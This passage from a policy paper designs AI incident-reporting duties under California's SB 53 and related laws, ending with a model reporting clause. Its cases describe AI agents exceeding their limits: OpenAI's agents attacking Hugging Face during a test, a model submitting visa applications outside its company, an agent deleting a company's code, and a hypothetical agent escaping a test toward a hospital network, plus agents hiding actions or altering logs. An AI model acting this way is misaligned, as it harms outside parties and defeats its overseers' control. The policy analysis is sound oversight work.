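As a cyber form, FIRE has fields for the times of an attack, the internet addresses involved, how the victim discovered the intrusion and what it did in response, but it has no section for the AI model. In a report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have described its agents and the test they were taking in the general description field, but officials cannot easily count or compare free-text answers from different companies. The OECD's categories include the type of model, the task it was performing and how independently it could act.

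A developer's report would also need facts that outsiders rarely know:

- the exact version of the model, and whether the company was training it, testing it or using it internally;
- the agent's instructions, tools and permissions;
- which safeguards were switched off, and which failed;
- whether the agent hid its actions or altered its logs;
- whether other copies of the model could do the same.

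Perset and colleagues accept that governments may want more detail about causes and remedies from people with privileged access. The OECD framework is therefore better as a common core than as a complete form for developers. A developer could attach a cyber form if an incident involved an intrusion, and omit it if an agent had only sent a false tip to the police. Adding AI questions to FIRE itself would be awkward because an authority that adds its own items no longer follows the format fully.

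A common core of questions could also connect reports from different people. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting, and using the contents of mandatory reports to guide the other two. The channels would still have to differ, because a portal that requires companies to prove their identity would not suit an engineer who wanted to report a problem anonymously. Wei and Heim treat anonymous reporting as a separate design choice.

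Perset and colleagues argue that countries should align their forms before they set up reporting systems, because changing them later would be costly and inefficient. California already has a form, but New York and Illinois will not start receiving reports until 1 January 2027. The three laws require reports with nearly the same contents, so their agencies could probably agree on one form without new legislation.

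## Whether a coherent system can be designed, and how a drafter would go about it

Equivalence clauses, preemption and shared portals repair laws that already exist. A drafter could instead try to prevent duplication, contradiction and gaps by studying the existing duties before writing a new one. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Reporting rules affect one another, so a rule that is sensible by itself can work badly alongside others.
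2. A drafter can foresee the important effects by comparing the rules.
3. The drafter has the power to adjust the new law to avoid them.
4. The benefit is worth the delay.

If all four are true, legislators should map the existing duties before enacting another. If one is only partly true, the argument supports a more modest kind of planning.

### Rules that affect one another

Ruhl and Salzman (2003), in *Mozart and the Red Queen*, studied what happens as environmental rules accumulate. They distinguish the work of understanding and obeying each rule from "system burdens", which come from the way rules combine. They imagine a country in which every rule is clear, fair and worth its cost, and a company there that hires 1,000 people to comply with 1,000 rules. Two of the employees do their jobs properly but undo each other's work. One removes thirsty plants to save water, and the other orders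 more of the same plants because an endangered species lives on them.

Their evidence from real companies is weaker. In their survey of environmental lawyers, 69% agreed that having far fewer rules would improve compliance and need not harm the environment. Government and private lawyers gave similar answers, which suggests that the result reflects more than industry complaints, but the survey measured opinion rather than compliance.

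Even without that survey, there is enough evidence to establish that incident-reporting rules interact with other rules. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms that fear lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records of incidents, so liability law can leave a company with little to put in a report that another law requires. There are also conflicts between public disclosure and police work, and between candour and penalties.

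### What a map can show

Ruhl and Salzman doubt that anyone can foresee such interactions. They say the full cost of a new rule is its own cost, plus the change it causes in the cost of every other rule, plus the effect of those changes on the new rule itself. They argue that regulators can't reliably estimate the indirect costs in advance. For example, a pollution rule might put people out of work several stages along a supply chain and so harm their children's health. They compare a government that tries to prune its rules to the emperor in the film *Amadeus*, who tells Mozart to cut a few notes but can't say which. They don't think adding more specific rules works either.

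This objection is much stronger for environmental law than for incident reporting, partly because incident reporting involves fewer rules. A set of 1,000 rules contains 499,500 pairs that might interact. The main duties on frontier developers number about 12, counting CIRCIA's future rule and treating the state breach laws as one, which makes 66 pairs, few enough for a drafter to read them all. The drafter's task is also easier than estimating a rule's total cost. For a given event, the drafter has to work out which duties apply, whether a company can obey them all, and whether anyone is told about the event.

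Testing SB 53 against real incidents would have exposed some of its gaps before it became law. In July 2025, two months before California enacted it, Wei and Heim listed an incident in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The bill's loss-of-control category didn't cover this incident, because nobody had died or been injured. A drafter who noticed that could then have decided whether officials needed to know about such events.

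A map cannot show how people will behave, such as whether companies will write guarded reports or officials will ignore them. It also cannot include kinds of incident that nobody has thought of. The second premise is therefore true of conflicts and gaps visible in the text of the laws, but mostly false of other conflicts and gaps.

### What one drafter can change

A drafter in Sacramento can decide what triggers a report under the new law, when it is due, what it must contain, who receives it, what legal protections apply, and whether to accept a copy of a report made under another law. These choices are enough to fill a gap and often enough to avoid adding a duplicate requirement. But the drafter cannot amend the GDPR, the SEC's rules or the laws of Illinois, and so cannot remove a contradiction caused by a prohibition in another jurisdiction's law.

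Some differences should also stay. Wei and Heim distinguish safety measures, which protect outsiders from an AI system, from security measures, which protect the system from outsiders. Sharing the details of a security weakness can help attackers, but other developers need the details of a safety hazard to avoid it themselves. A single confidentiality rule for both would either reveal too much about security weaknesses or withhold safety information that developers need. Reports that serve different purposes should also stay separate, because merging them would make the system simpler but less useful.

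Sceptics of harmonisation also worry that companies and governments will use coherence as an excuse to weaken rules. New York made its rules more consistent with California's by dropping its duty to report thefts of model weights that injured nobody. The Digital Omnibus simplifies reporting but also raises the threshold for reporting data breaches. Neither dropping the duty nor raising the threshold was necessary to make reports simpler to file.

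Supporters can reply that fewer reports may be a legitimate aim. If officials cannot read everything they receive, dropping the least useful reports could help them notice the serious ones. Harmonisation can also extend a duty, as the FRONTIER Act would for thefts of weights from frontier developers. A legislature can separate harmonising duties from reducing them by publishing a list of the events that companies must report now but would not have to report after the change. Its members would then have to defend each removal openly and could not just call it simplification.

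### Whether the benefit justifies the delay

A duplicate report is a small burden for a large developer, so saving paperwork would not justify leaving a serious gap open for years. Finding a gap before enactment is more valuable and need not take long. Comparing 12 duties with 20 incidents means answering 240 questions. If each takes an hour, one lawyer could finish in six working weeks. Agreeing on common rules with other authorities takes far longer, as CIRCIA's delays show. A drafter can do the comparison and enact the duty without waiting for those agreements.

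Making the comparison a legal requirement could cause a different delay. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that American law has responded to increasingly sophisticated agencies by adding layers of procedure, which make the agencies rigid without ensuring democratic control over them. A compulsory map could become another layer. For example, a developer might ask a court to strike down a reporting duty because the map had omitted one state's law. Legislators can avoid this by treating the map as a working document, or by stating in the law that errors in the map don't affect the duty.

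### A quick duty with a review date

The rival view is that legislators should enact a separate duty quickly and correct it later. California's SB 53 illustrates the strengths of this approach. It took effect three months after enactment, so when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the following July, legislators could question officials about a law already in force. In November, less than a year after the duty began, Governor Newsom published recommendations that, according to Random Lengths News, would expand incident reporting.

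*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting too early may entrench ineffective rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. Singer and colleagues see SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence, and expect later policies to build on it.

However, a narrow reporting duty produces no evidence about the events it leaves out. California learned of the flaw in SB 53 from Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators, not from an incident report filed under the Act. An official who reviewed only the reports on file could conclude that everything was working well. Newsom's review began with an executive order in September, after the attack had become public. SB 53's own yearly review does not cover the definition of an incident.

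Early mistakes also last. Singer and colleagues warn that California's initial choices will shape how it manages risks for years, and New York and Illinois have already copied its definition of an incident. Ruhl and Salzman call this kind of effect path dependence.

Enacting a duty quickly is still better than having none while several authorities negotiate. But spending six weeks comparing laws and incidents does much less harm than enacting a bad definition that two other states then adopt. The review date should not end the duty automatically, because the gap would then reopen if the legislature failed to act.

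### Seven design decisions

Wei and Heim's framework divides the design of a reporting system into seven decisions. The table applies it to a possible duty to report events that SB 53 omits. In their terms, a hazard is a flaw in a system, and the hazard becomes a "situation" once the system is exposed to the outside world.

| Decision | Options in the framework | Possible choice for a new duty |
|---|---|---|
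| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning, with penalties only for false, late or missing reports |
| Who reports and who receives | Companies, employees, users, victims and others; governments at various levels | Frontier developers must report to a state office, and anyone else may |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety, plus the theft of model weights |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
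| Enforcement | Mandatory or voluntary | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for others |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential for companies, with optional anonymity for individuals |
| Action after the report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Urgent warnings to those at risk, and a yearly public summary |

The choice of policy goal affects most of the other design choices. The framework doesn't cover deadlines or how new duties fit with existing ones, so a drafter also needs a procedure for deciding those.

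### A drafting sequence

A drafter could work in this order:

1. Fix the purpose by naming the decision that officials will make with a report. To warn other developers about an escaped agent, officials need to know which flaw the agent exploited, but not which manager approved the test.

2. List the duties that already apply to the same companies, including those outside AI law. Record each one's trigger, clock, recipient and required contents, and any limits on how officials may use the report.

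3. Test those duties on about 20 real incidents, including near misses and some harmless events that officials would rather not hear about. For each, record who must tell whom, and who knew the important facts. Public databases are a good start, but no single source is complete. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%.

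4. Write a trigger for the important events that no rule covers. It should depend on facts that a company can establish early, and the drafter should look for ways to evade it. Some state breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts in which the intruder also took the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a finding that states which closed this loophole received 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

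5. Decide how to treat each overlap. Reports should stay separate if the recipients need different facts, or if one recipient punishes and the other depends on candour. The office can accept a copy of another report if it covers the same event, contains the necessary facts and arrives in time. A joint channel works best when several agencies need the same first alert. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center, for example, takes reports at a single contact point and passes environmental damage to the Environmental Protection Agency and railway accidents to the Federal Railroad Administration.

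6. Align the clocks, beginning with the moment they start. Because SB 53 leaves "discover" undefined, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* advises company lawyers to define it themselves, so two companies could start counting on different days. "Reasonable belief" is the better starting point. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests varying the time limit with severity, from 24 hours for the worst incidents to 15 days for the mildest. A company would then have to judge severity before it knew its deadline. A short first notice for every urgent event, with details later, avoids that problem. Full alignment is unlikely in any case. Schwab and colleagues report that India has placed AI-assisted exploitation under an existing duty with a six-hour limit.

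7. Send the report's legal protections with every copy. Otherwise a company will write the report for the least protective recipient. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, cites the EU's aviation rules as evidence that a law can require reports without punishing the people who make them. Those rules also require the removal of identifying details. The paper recommends replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains several reports. With so few frontier laboratories, however, categories that broad might tell other developers very little.

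8. Fund the recipient to sort the reports and act on the urgent ones.

9. Schedule a review that looks beyond the reports on file. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* suggests that governments support independent incident databases to check what companies report. Reviewers could compare the two and ask why an incident in the database never reached the office.

### Sorting the reports

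Triage means separating false alarms from real incidents and deciding which need attention first. Singer and colleagues include it among the decisions California must make at the start. It is difficult because AI incidents have no standard classification, as Sidhu and colleagues point out. Two state offices could give the same report different priorities.

The amount of work depends heavily on how the law treats near misses. Mitiga counted about 20 incidents a month, and Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses can be up to 300 times as common as harmful events. At that ratio, developers would have 6,000 near misses to report each month, and an office would need about 38 full-time staff just to read the reports at an hour each. The estimate was not made for AI and may be far too high here, but it is a good reason to prefer quarterly lists to individual reports. Five developers would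 submit 20 lists a year.

For urgent reports, officials could first ask whether anyone is still in danger, then whether the same fault might exist at other companies, and finally whether the developer's account is plausible. The last two questions require people who understand AI models. Cal OES now employs at least one, Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report.

Companies also need to see that reporting has some effect. The US railway industry has a confidential system modelled on NASA's aviation one, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined it, according to Wei and Heim, and some left because they thought it ineffective. A legal duty would stop AI developers from leaving, but they could still report only the minimum. A prompt reply, and later a useful warning based on other companies' reports, would give them a better reason to be thorough.

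### A model clause

The following clause would add to SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident. "The Office" means Cal OES.

1. A frontier developer must notify the Office within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that:
   - a frontier model that the developer was training, testing or using internally exceeded its instructions or limits and affected a person, account or computer system outside the developer; or
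   - someone copied the weights of an unpublished frontier model without permission.
2. Every three months, a frontier developer must send the Office a list of near misses. A near miss is an event that would probably have become a critical safety incident, or reportable under paragraph 1, if chance had not prevented it.
3. Actions that arise from the same fault count as one event.
4. A notice under paragraph 1 must state what happened, what the model or intruder reached, and whether any danger continues. The developer may instead send a copy of its report to another authority about the same event, if the copy contains these facts and arrives by the same deadline.
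5. No court or official of this state may use a notice or list, or any copy of one, as evidence against the developer, except in a case about false, late or missing reports. This paragraph does not protect the underlying facts or documents.
6. The Office must assess each notice within 24 hours and warn anyone in urgent danger.
7. Each year, the Office must publish a list of known incidents that this section did not cover, and recommend any changes.

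The first part of paragraph 1 also covers models that an attacker has misdirected, so the developer doesn't have to establish the cause before reporting. Paragraph 5 has less effect than its wording suggests because California cannot bind federal agencies, federal courts or other governments.

### The clause applied to three events

In the earlier data breach example, where chatbot logs leaked, the developer owed 14 filings. The clause would not add another, because no model exceeded its limits and nobody took any model's weights.

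The clause would not remove any of the 11 duplicates either, and it would fail to cover a danger specific to AI. If the logs showed how users had got past the model's safeguards, the intruder would have a set of working methods, and the developer would not have to tell any AI official. Adding "information that could defeat a safeguard" to the trigger would cover this leak, but it might also cover almost any large set of chat logs.

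**A control incident.** The clause would apply to the visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted in May and August 2026, because the model affected a system outside the company and the clause doesn't require harm. Anthropic could have sent Cal OES a copy of its voluntary report to the federal government if that report contained the required facts and arrived in time.

Under paragraph 3, if Anthropic had reported the first applications in May, it could argue that those in August arose from the same fault and needed no second notice. But a recurrence would be important to report, because it would show that the repair had failed. The paragraph should require a new notice whenever a fault recurs after the developer has reported it.

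The clause would also do nothing about slow detection, so it needs a monitoring duty alongside it. That duty would have to be broader than the one OpenAI has proposed, because the visa website was open to anyone.

The clause also excludes agents that customers run. If a travel company's agent submitted the same forms, neither the travel company nor the model's developer would have to report it. Including customers' agents would close that gap, but the Office might then receive a report about every email an agent sent to the wrong person.

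Suppose an agent escapes from a test through an unknown flaw in widely used software and tries to enter a hospital's network. The network happens to be offline for maintenance, so the agent reaches nothing. Because only chance prevented a reportable event, the developer must include this near miss in its next quarterly list.

That could be almost three months later, and other developers may be running tests with the same flawed software. The clause should require notice within 72 hours if the fault is likely to exist elsewhere. The developer would also need to alert the software's maker, which the clause doesn't currently require.

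Like Moran's bill, the clause excludes attempts that the developer's own safeguards blocked. That is sensible for a single attempt, but the clause would still apply if a filter blocked 500 attempts in a week, and officials would probably want to know how close that filter was to failing. A numerical threshold might help, although a developer could stay below it by changing how it counted attempts.

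The developer also decides whether an event "would probably" have become reportable. In the visa-form case, the State Department had its own record of what the model did, but a near miss may leave no record outside the company. If the developer leaves it off the list, the Office may learn of it only from an employee.
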